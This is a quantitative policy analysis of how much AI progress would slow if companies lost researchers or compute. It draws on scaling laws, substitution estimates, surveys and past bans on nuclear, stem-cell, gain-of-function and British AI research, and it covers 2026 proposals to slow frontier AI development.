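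They doubt that the last point matters much, because AI researchers made progress between 2012 and 2025 with amounts of compute that differed more than ten-million-fold. They also imagine aliens whose researchers are as slow as SlowCorp's. NormalCorp would look like an enormous improvement to these aliens, so the present human level is not obviously the point where extra labour stops helping. This is a fair reply to the assumption that today's companies are near a natural limit, but it does not show how far away the limit is.

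Researchers' guesses about how much extra labour would speed up progress are lower. Forethought cites a survey of five AI researchers who considered replacing every researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. They expected overall AI progress to become 2 to 20 times faster, with a geometric mean of five.

### What AI researchers expected from half the effort

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences to imagine the previous decade with 500 researchers, of the same quality, where there had really been 1,000. The median answer was that AI capabilities would have progressed 25 percent less.

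| Change over the past decade | Median expected loss of progress (%) |
|---|---|
| Half the researcher effort | 25 |
| Half the funding | 35 |
| Half the work on training datasets | 50 |
| Half the progress in algorithms | 50 |
| Cost of hardware falls fivefold, not twentyfold | 60 |

If halving effort reduces progress by 25 percent, the elasticity is about 0.4. This is not a direct estimate of λ, because the question left open what would have happened to compute, and because it covered about ten years of progress, over which the effect of a cut would have faded.

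If progress were simply the sum of what hardware and algorithms contributed, halving both contributions would reduce progress by 50 percent, but the two median estimates add up to a 110 percent reduction. Respondents may have thought that better algorithms and cheaper hardware are each of little use without the other, or they may have overestimated the effect of whichever change they were asked about. Each person saw only a random selection of the questions, and only 17 percent of those invited took part.

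The survey's 25 percent is several times the 5 to 6 percent in the earlier calculation. One reason may be that AI research used far less compute for most of the decade before 2022, so people were a larger part of the total effort. The survey is therefore better evidence about AI research in that period than about AI companies in 2026.

### When AI does part of the research

AI systems now do some of the work of AI researchers, but it is unclear whether this makes human staff matter less. Cunningham and colleagues collect several measures from 2026. Technical workers surveyed by the evaluation group METR believed AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Staff at Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain from the company's Claude models, but Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Anthropic's engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per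 day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

How much progress would slow if the humans left depends on whether the AI systems can work without them, which such figures do not measure. Suppose AI has made a company's researchers four times as productive. If every AI system needs a person to direct it, losing half the people still removes half the labour, and progress slows by 11 percent as before. If the AI systems can work alone, they supply three quarters of the labour and would keep supplying that amount if people left. Losing half the people then removes only an eighth of the labour, and progress slows by about 2 percent.

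Tadepalli's model covers the cases in between. It divides research into many tasks, some of which only humans can do, and assumes that every kind of task is needed. A company then assigns its people and its AI systems wherever they add most. Research capacity is

[α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do, L is the number of human researchers and X is the labour that AI supplies, counted in human researchers. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.61 in Tadepalli's main calculation. When AI can do so many tasks that people have to share in them to stay fully employed, capacity is simply L + X.

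The next table uses this formula to show how much research capacity a company would lose if half its human researchers left.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour: loss (%) | AI labour 100 times human labour: loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 44 | 49 |
| 90 percent | 9 | 24 |
| All | 5 | 0.5 |

More AI labour makes human researchers more important as long as some tasks still require humans, because a company finishes everything else quickly and then has to wait for its people. As AI labour grows without limit, capacity becomes proportional to the number of humans, so losing half of them halves capacity. Human researchers matter less, however, when AI learns to do more kinds of task.

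These figures are losses of research capacity before adjusting for duplicated work. With λ at 0.5, a 44 percent loss of capacity would slow progress by about 25 percent. The model leaves out compute for experiments. If compute could partly replace researchers, losing staff would slow progress less.

Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon to estimate how fast the human-only share is shrinking. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in 50 percent of attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli's central estimate is that each doubling lets AI do about 60 percent of the work that previously only humans could do, with a range of about 30 to 73 percent depending on the assumptions.

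At that pace, the share of tasks that need humans would shrink faster than AI labour grows. In 80 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, the supply of AI labour eventually limits progress, and the number of human researchers would then hardly matter. In the other 20 percent, humans remain the bottleneck and research capacity stays proportional to their number.

The prediction depends on the assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. Choosing a research direction may take a person an afternoon and still be harder for AI than a week of programming. There is some evidence that AI is improving at such decisions too. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the company's 2025 models. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could speed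 up the parts of research whose results are easy to check while progress on the rest stays slow.

### Losing the help of better AI

Cutting human researchers also delays the better AI systems that would have helped with later research. Cunningham and colleagues provide figures that can be used to roughly estimate this added loss. They calculate that AI improvement would sustain itself, without more staff or compute, if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's reported fourfold productivity gain, spread over the 16 points between two of its models, is a compound gain of about 9 percent per point.

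The feedback is thus a little under 60 percent as strong as it would need to be. Each loss of progress causes another more than half as large, which multiplies the eventual loss by about 2.3. Halving the human staff would leave algorithmic efficiency about 41 percent below its former path, instead of 21 percent. The feedback is probably weaker than this estimate, because the reported gain is probably too high, but it seems to be getting stronger. If it passed the 15 percent threshold, the gap would keep widening instead of settling at a fixed size.

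If AI did all the research, dismissing the remaining human researchers would not slow progress. Progress would then speed up if r were above 1, meaning that each doubling of software efficiency took less than twice as much work as the one before, and slow down if r were below 1. Forethought illustrates this with imaginary AI researchers who each write one paper a month and double in number whenever their software becomes twice as efficient. The first doubling takes one researcher two papers, and so two months. There are then two researchers, who need three months for the second doubling if it takes six papers, but only a month and a half if it takes three.

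## How much of AI progress depends on compute rather than people?

Halving a leading AI company's compute would probably slow its progress more than halving its staff would. The company uses compute to train the models it releases, to run experiments that test new methods, and increasingly to run AI systems that do some of the research.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law describes how a model's performance improves with more training compute. These laws are an unusually well-measured case of diminishing returns. Each equal gain in performance has needed roughly the same multiple of compute, whether performance means predicting unseen text or scoring well on tests.

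The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score, provides an example. Cunningham and colleagues take from Epoch AI's data that

score = constant + 6.5 · ln(training compute)

Ten times as much compute therefore adds 6.5 × ln 10, or about 15 points. A developer that starts with one unit of compute needs nine more units for the first 15 points, 90 more for the next 15, and 900 more for the 15 after that.

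The same curve limits the damage from a cut. According to Epoch AI, the best models' scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, each lost point equals a little under a month of progress.

| Cut in training compute | Points lost | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.7 | 2.5 weeks |
| 50 percent | 4.5 | 4 months |
| 90 percent | 15 | 13 months |

These delay estimates assume that researchers keep finding better methods at the old rate. A scaling law describes what a known method achieves with more compute, so it doesn't include λ or β. A cut that also reduces experiments slows progress further, and the table omits this effect.

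### Small gains in prediction, large gains in use

Developers usually measure how well a model predicts text by its loss, which is lower for better models. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) for comparing companies' models by this measure. He gave OpenAI's figures as log-perplexity, a standard way of stating loss. They were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Loss fell by less than a quarter from GPT-3.5 to the last of these models, while ability rose from writing passable essays to doing original research.

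One reason is that even a low error rate causes many failures on long tasks. Suppose a model gets 1 percent of steps wrong and a single mistake ruins the work. It will complete a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time. If the error rate falls to half a percent, it will succeed about 61 percent of the time, and the length of task it can complete half the time will double from 69 steps to 138. Halving the error rate again would double that length again. Each halving may take far more compute than the last, but it also makes a much larger set of tasks feasible.

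Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training on tasks such as writing code and solving science problems. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those are scores on the Epoch index, as they appear to be, scaling alone would have required about 30 times as much training compute to gain the same 22 points.

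Models that anyone can download show a similar pattern. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models with the same underlying loss and found that their scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best downloadable models (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' own models.

### Most research compute goes to experiments

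Final training runs use a small part of companies' research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 percent of its research and development compute for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments, defined as training that did not directly affect a released model. Other researchers have estimated similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

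If OpenAI had lost half of this compute in 2024, it could have kept its final training runs at full size and cut its experiments by 56 percent. Its next model would have been hardly worse. Most of the harm would have come later, as with a cut in basic research funding, because its researchers would have tested far fewer ideas for the models after that.

How much the lost experiments matter depends on the weight that compute has in research. If salaries are a third of spending and λ is 0.5, as in the calculation for halving the staff, halving the compute for research slows software progress by 21 percent, compared with 11 percent for halving the staff. A model by Ryan Greenblatt, co-author of the comparison with SlowCorp, gives people more weight. It makes software progress proportional to

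labour^0.55 · compute^0.45

With these weights, halving labour slows progress by 32 percent and halving compute slows it by 27 percent. Both losses are larger than in the first calculation because the exponents add up to 1, equivalent to a λ of 1. With a λ of 0.5, the losses would be 17 and 14 percent. Whether people or chips matter more for finding better software therefore depends on which model is used. However, a company that loses chips also has to train smaller AI models or give up even more experiments.

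### Can chips replace researchers?

Both calculations assume that compute can replace researchers moderately well. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They use the idea production function, with research effort made up of compute for research (K) and staff (L):

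research effort = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ sets the weight of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, the scarcer input limits research.

A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will buy more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. How much more it buys reveals σ:

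ln(K/L) = σ · ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Compute became much cheaper over the decade while wages did not fall, and the companies' compute per employee rose even faster than the price of compute fell relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, compute and staff would be good substitutes, and companies would use about six times as much compute per employee when the price of compute halves relative to wages.

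But an experiment that was informative in 2016 may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replace K with the number of experiments that a company can run near the size of its largest models:

experiments = x · K / T

T is the compute used for final training runs, and x accounts for learning from smaller tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, x is 1,000. Because the largest models grew so quickly, the price of a near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as would be expected if staff could not substitute for experiments. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

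The next table applies the two results to cuts in staff and in research compute, again with salaries at a third of spending and λ at 0.5. It sets σ to 0 in the second version and keeps final training runs at their old size.

| What the company loses | Slowdown if σ = 2.58 (%) | Slowdown if σ = 0 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half its staff | 10 | 29 |
| 90 percent of its staff | 21 | 68 |
| Half its research compute | 19 | 29 |
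| 90 percent of its research compute | 44 | 68 |

If the first version is right, a company that loses most of its researchers but keeps its chips can still make nearly four fifths of its former progress. If the second is right, losing either researchers or chips leaves some of the other idle, so a company that has already lost half of one could give up half of the other without slowing down any further.

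In the second version, compute affects the search for better methods only through the ratio of K to T. A company that halves the compute for both its experiments and its final training runs can therefore test as many ideas at near full size as before. Its methods would improve at the old rate, and it would lose only the 4.5 points from training a smaller model. If a company instead doubles the size of its final runs without adding compute for research, it can run only half as many of these experiments. Even if no researchers leave, its search for better methods slows by 29 percent.

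There is some reason to prefer the second version. If the size of final training runs made no difference to the experiments that researchers need, accounting for it should have barely changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate fell sharply. However, the first version has better data, and if both versions are wrong, the comparison is weak evidence.

The data behind both estimates are poor. There are only 27 yearly observations, the headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. An estimate by You for the same company and year puts research compute at nine times the compute used for final training runs. The size of the ratio doesn't affect σ if the ratio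 is constant. But if companies shifted compute towards experiments over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because it assumes that the number of near-full-size experiments stayed constant.

Whitfill and Wu report that their checks gave similar results, but one check, which calculates the price of compute differently, lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. The new estimate is below 1, though not reliably so, and compute and staff may therefore be neither very good nor very poor substitutes. The middle assumption of σ at 1 is still reasonable for small cuts, but the evidence hardly narrows the range for a cut of 90 percent.

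### Methods that pay off only at large scale

A cut in compute could also make existing methods less valuable. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), as reported by Cunningham and colleagues, argue that efficiency in the first stage of training has improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Over five years, those rates would compound to a 98-fold gain for the largest models and less than an eightfold gain for small ones. If so, much of what counts as algorithmic progress would benefit only developers with enough compute to use it.

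The size of this gap is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has fallen 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. That is about the same rate Gundlach and colleagues give for the largest models.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of a model works on each piece of text. This design might make training 1.1 times as efficient for a run of 10^20 operations and four times as efficient for one of 10^25. If the benefit changes by the same factor with each tenfold change in compute, that factor is about 1.3. On the Epoch curve, a 90 percent cut in compute would then mean a loss of nearly 17 points instead of 15, and several such methods together would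 make the loss larger.

Past estimates of r, the return to research, may be too high for the same reason. If companies discover a method and then train with a thousand times more compute, they credit researchers with a gain that came partly from the extra compute. Davidson thinks the error is small because companies probably measure progress over months, too short a time for compute to grow much.

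In Davidson's example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with three times as many in 2026. Its old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of scale, the company could use the new methods to train a model with only 10^25 operations, then estimate how much compute the old methods would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations, the new methods are 2.5 times as efficient at that scale, and the estimate of r falls by about a quarter. These numbers are invented too, and he asks AI companies to publish the real ones.

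Even if Davidson is right about the measurement, a long freeze in compute could slow AI progress considerably, because researchers would not have the larger training runs that would have made the methods they discover during the freeze more valuable.

### How much came from larger training runs?

In December 2026 Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Outside estimates had typically been too high.

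This matters because outsiders usually estimate how much of the improvement came from more compute and attribute the rest to better methods. The table does this for the Epoch index, using a gain of 14 points a year and 6.5 points for each e-fold increase in compute.

| Growth in training compute each year | Points from compute | Points from better methods | Implied yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
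| 4.5-fold | 9.8 | 4.2 | 1.9-fold |
| Twofold | 4.5 | 9.5 | 4.3-fold |
| None | 0 | 14 | 8.6-fold |

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which corresponds to the top row. If compute has recently grown more slowly than that, methods account for most of the improvement. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithmic progress makes up 60 to 80 percent of AI progress, which is close to the middle row.

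The subtraction is only as accurate as the curve it relies on. Epoch AI found that models without reasoning training gained 6 points a year, less than 4.5-fold growth in compute should have produced even without better methods. Kaplan's figure covers most Claude models but not all. A reader replying in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) thinks Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations. According to backslashN, Kaplan's figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic has not simply moved the missing compute to a later stage of training.

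Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are consistent if most compute goes to finding better methods. A company can train a frontier model with a modest final run because it has already used many times as much compute on experiments. A rival that copied the methods would need much less compute, but a company that lost its chips would find fewer new methods.

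### The faster fall in loss

The loss of OpenAI's models began falling much faster in 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under standard scaling laws, one would have expected the decline to slow.

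Loss falling seven times faster does not necessarily mean that research became seven times as productive. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then released a model around March 2026 that combined two years of ordinary research with compute that had been available but unused. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described that model as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

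The numbers are compatible with this explanation. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 by 0.08, about the same as the slow trend's total improvement over the whole period before the break, so there may have been almost no net improvement between GPT-4 and early 2026. At the faster rate, loss fell by about 0.12 between February and mid-November. Averaged over those months and the two years before them, that is about 0.04 a year, which is twice the earlier rate rather than seven times. Gw does not claim to have proved this explanation, but it is simpler than a sudden jump in research productivity, and a few more models should show whether the faster rate lasts.

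The episode also illustrates how research progress can stay hidden when a lab lacks usable compute or fails to use it. If gw is right, OpenAI's researchers kept finding improvements for two years while its models' loss barely changed. Cutting the number of researchers during those years would have had little visible effect until 2026.

### When chips supply the labour

Compute and people are becoming harder to separate because AI systems that do research run on chips. METR estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that when AI helps a company's researchers get more done, the company also has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Allowing for growth in experiment compute reduces AI's share to less than half.

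A cut in chips then reduces labour as well as experiments. Suppose, as before, that AI systems supply three quarters of a company's research labour and can work without people. Losing half the chips removes three eighths of the labour and half the experiments, which under Greenblatt's weights slows software progress by 43 percent. Losing half the human staff slows it by only 7 percent. If each AI system needs a person to direct it, losing half the staff slows progress by 32 percent, still less than halving the chips does.

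## What happens when a whole field is halted?

If everybody in a field stops working, discovery stops, and after long enough there may be nobody left who knows how to restart it. After a very large cut, by contrast, the few remaining researchers can still make discoveries at a surprisingly high rate, and can later train others.

### Partial and complete bans

If λ is 0.4, a ban that removes 90 percent of a field's worldwide research effort would leave 40 percent of its discovery rate, and one that removes 99 percent would leave 16 percent. The table compares these results with those under two other assumptions.

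| Effort that remains | Discovery rate, λ = 0.4 (%) | Discovery rate, duplication model (%) | Discovery rate, λ = 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 40 | 27 | 10 |
| 1 percent | 16 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 0.1 percent | 6.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The middle column uses the Poisson model of independent discovery, with an average of three finders per result before the ban. It is more believable than the first column for very deep cuts, because λ rises towards 1 as duplication disappears. In both columns, a partial ban prevents a smaller share of discoveries than the share of research it stops, and stopping the last participants has the largest effect.

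The slowdown also depends on who escapes the ban. If output follows the log-normal distribution from the earlier example, with σ = 1, the most productive tenth of researchers supply 39 percent of the effort. If only they continue, the field keeps 69 percent of its discovery rate when λ is 0.4.

But the formula can also overstate how much the remaining researchers discover, because some work needs a team. Suppose a field of 1,000 people has 50 teams of 20, and no project can run with fewer than 20 people. If 90 percent leave at random, each team has about two members left, and all work stops until the remaining 100 people regroup into five full teams. If 99 percent leave, the remaining ten cannot form even one team, so the discovery rate is zero, whereas the formula with λ at 0.4 gives 16 percent of the original rate.

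Research materials raise a similar problem. A laboratory that loses a cell line or a strain of mice can usually get a replacement from another laboratory. After a complete halt, there may be no laboratory left to supply one.

### Losing the know-how

The best-known argument that a halted field can go backwards concerns nuclear weapons. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down, store and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody could (definitions quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). So people mostly learn tacit knowledge by working with those who have it.

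Physicists underestimated how much tacit knowledge building an atomic bomb would take. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller against joining the Los Alamos laboratory because he thought the design work would hardly be a challenge. The laboratory eventually employed thousands of people, many of them on engineering problems the physicists had not expected.

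MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if weapons design stopped and the designers trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to redo some of the original work, and the amount would depend on the length of the halt. If careers last 35 years and their starting dates are evenly spread, about a seventh of the designers would retire during a five-year halt, and all of them during a 35-year one.

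An American experiment in the 1960s suggests the opposite. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the weapons laboratory at Livermore chose three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one without access to secret information. They succeeded. However, they only had to produce a design on paper, while much of the tacit knowledge MacKenzie and Spinardi describe concerns making a design work. They also knew from the start that a bomb was possible. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of this tacit knowledge as only one part of permanently dismantling a weapons programme, along with breaking up its materials, skills and institutions.

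A halt of a few years mostly leaves a field where it was, but a halt lasting a generation could undo some of its earlier progress. Computer science would probably lose less than weapons design because its results include working code that anyone can copy and run.

### Stem cells and the ways around a ban

A ban often moves research instead of ending it. Researchers may go abroad, find private money, switch to a related subject or work in secret. Even a gap in funding can push people out of a country. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) found that when a laboratory's only main NIH grant lapsed for more than 30 days, its staff became 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, a 40 percent increase. About half of those who stopped working in the United States appear to have left the country permanently.

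The best-measured restriction of a whole field began in August 2001, when President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them destroys embryos. Scientists could use federal money only for cell lines that already existed, though they could still create and study new lines with private or state money. The limits lasted until March 2009.

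Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting papers that cited 16 founding papers of the field. For comparison, they used RNA interference, a method of silencing genes that also took off in 1998 and faced no restrictions. They calculated how far American stem cell research fell behind other countries' after allowing for the trend in RNA interference.

| Years | US shortfall (%) |
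|---|---|
| 2002–2003 | 59 |
| 2004–2007 | 29 |
| 2007 alone | No clear difference |

The recovery began before much state funding had arrived. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, but those elsewhere did not. Furman and colleagues attribute this partly to private money. Harvard founded a stem cell institute in 2004, and by 2006 donors had given it about $50 million. Americans who worked with foreign colleagues also fell behind less.

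Private money was an imperfect substitute. Fred Gage, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, told The Scientist (*Bush and Science at Loggerheads*) that he was limiting his work on human embryonic cells. To do more, he would have had to raise funds and set up a separate laboratory with its own staff and equipment.

In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells and found that the limits had no significant effect on total American output up to 2010. This conflicts less than it seems to with the shortfall that Furman and colleagues found. Only 42 of the papers appeared in the first five years after scientists isolated the cells in 1998, so the total is weak evidence about the years when Furman and colleagues found the largest shortfall.

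Vakili and colleagues also compared the US with ten countries that had tighter constraints. Most of these countries banned research on human embryonic cells. The table shows each group's share of the world's papers.

| Countries | Human embryonic stem cells (%) | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 (%) | RNA interference (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34 | 29 | 34 |
| Ten constrained countries | 11 | 28 | 25 |
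| 34 flexible countries | 54 | 43 | 37 |

The constrained countries, which include Germany, France and Japan, produced less than half as much embryonic research as their other work would suggest. Public opposition may explain part of the gap, but outlawing the research seems to have held it back much more than withdrawing one source of funding did. The flexible countries' larger share suggests that much of the work was done there instead.

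US states provided $250 million for the research in 2007, and the work became concentrated in the states that funded it, above all California and Massachusetts. American scientists also worked more with colleagues in countries with flexible policies. The clearest lasting loss was in creating new cell lines, which the policy targeted, but this work made up less than a tenth of the field's papers.

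The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* says the policy probably helped research on other stem cells by directing more federal money to it. In 2007, teams in Japan and the US turned ordinary human skin cells into cells that behave much like embryonic ones. So when one method is banned, researchers may still be able to reach its main goal another way.

### Pauses in genetic engineering and virus research

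Scientists themselves called the most famous pause. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other American biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried that these experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, new toxins, or genes from animal viruses. Other research in molecular biology continued. In February 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed to resume most of the experiments under safety rules.

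The technique was only about two years old, so there is no earlier trend from which to calculate a loss. The lasting harm was probably small, since researchers had bacteria producing human insulin by 1978. The pause was unusually easy to keep because it lasted seven months, few laboratories had the necessary skills, and leaders of the field had asked for it.

A longer pause began in October 2014, after safety lapses at American government laboratories. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) announced a halt to new federal funding for some experiments that give viruses new abilities. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, the pause covered work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible through the air among mammals. It applied to every federal agency,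 but an agency's head could allow work urgently needed for public health or national security.

The pause affected 21 projects, but officials later exempted ten, the NIH's director said when it ended in December 2017 (Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*). The remaining 11 are too few to show how much discovery slowed, and research could continue in other countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that scientists with American affiliations contributed to about half of the papers from 2000 to mid-2022 on adding or removing such abilities.

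Suppose the US supplies half the effort in such a field and all the US work stops. World discovery falls to 50 percent of its former rate if λ is 1, and to 76 percent if λ is 0.4. If two fifths of the American researchers keep working abroad or in secret, the figures rise to 70 and 87 percent.

Rules can also slow research without halting it. *Pathogen Security*, a review of American laboratory rules, describes a study by Dias and colleagues that compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the government tightened its controls in 2002. The study found that the number of papers rose, but funding rose faster. Papers per million dollars fell from 17 to 3 for anthrax and from 14 to 6 for Ebola, compared with a fall from 26 to 17 for a bacterium the rules didn't cover. The controls may not explain the whole difference, because a sudden increase in funding for a small field would lower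 its output per dollar anyway.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered new restrictions on gain-of-function research on viruses. According to Live Science's *Trump admin wants to curtail 'gain-of-function' research*, the NIH then moved to cancel dozens of studies, including some that its own scientists had judged safe.

### British AI after the Lighthill report

AI research nearly halted in Britain after 1973. That year, the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the Science Research Council that AI had achieved far less than its researchers had promised. Public funding then fell sharply, and substantial AI research survived at only a few universities, including Edinburgh. Some researchers moved to the United States.

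Those who stayed still produced important work. In 1977 researchers at Edinburgh completed a fast version of Prolog, a logic-based programming language that AI researchers in many countries came to use. The government began funding AI generously again in 1983, under its Alvey programme, after Japan announced a large programme of its own. It is hard to say how much Britain lost in those ten years, because American funders also cut AI research in the mid-1970s, which leaves no good comparison. Britain's later decision to rebuild suggests that its government thought the loss was serious.

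### Proposals to slow AI

In 2026, several groups inside and outside the AI industry called for slower progress. Nolan (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta had asked the US government to help build a plan for a slowdown. The same month, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, argued that people cannot prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) but can delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

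In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, arguing that AI was improving too fast for work on preventing its risks to keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Within hours, the four largest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). The voluntary accord that six companies signed with President Trump later that month covered internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it did not limit the pace of development.

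On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The limits would rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argue that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind careless ones.

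They suggest perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible basis for the thresholds. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not fully reflect what models gain from step-by-step reasoning. The same article reports that the proposal does not explain how anyone would enforce the limits. In a commentary on the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

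Both companies have shown that they can pause work temporarily. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its strongest model in September, reportedly after a series of security incidents. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). These pauses covered particular models, and the companies' researchers could keep looking for better methods.

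#### Would the work move elsewhere?

Those who think slowing AI is feasible can point to its dependence on very large numbers of chips, which are easier to count than researchers or ideas. A few companies also do most of the leading work, so an agreement needs few signatories to cover a large share of it.

Any partial ban leaves some researchers free to continue, and secrecy makes this weakness worse. If five companies each discover the same improvements and hide them from one another, stopping four hardly slows the fifth. An agreement that leaves out a single leading company could therefore achieve very little. The American stem cell limits are also a poor model for AI, because they restricted federal funding and most AI research is privately funded. A government would need to restrict the research itself, as Germany and others did with embryo research.

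In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Altman, Brockman and Sutskever doubted that anyone could stop superintelligence. They argued that the cost of building it falls every year while the number of builders rises, so stopping it would require something like worldwide surveillance, and even that might fail. Better training methods would weaken milder limits too. If training became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a fixed ceiling on training compute would allow a model that would have needed 27 times that much compute at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the ceiling or also restrict research on methods.

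Amodei (2026) takes a middle position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits of AI. He wants democratic governments to manage the pace of development together with the industry, and the US to seek an understanding with China while still restricting chip exports. A leader can also slow down alone for about as long as its lead lasts, and for longer if its rivals depend on copying its methods.

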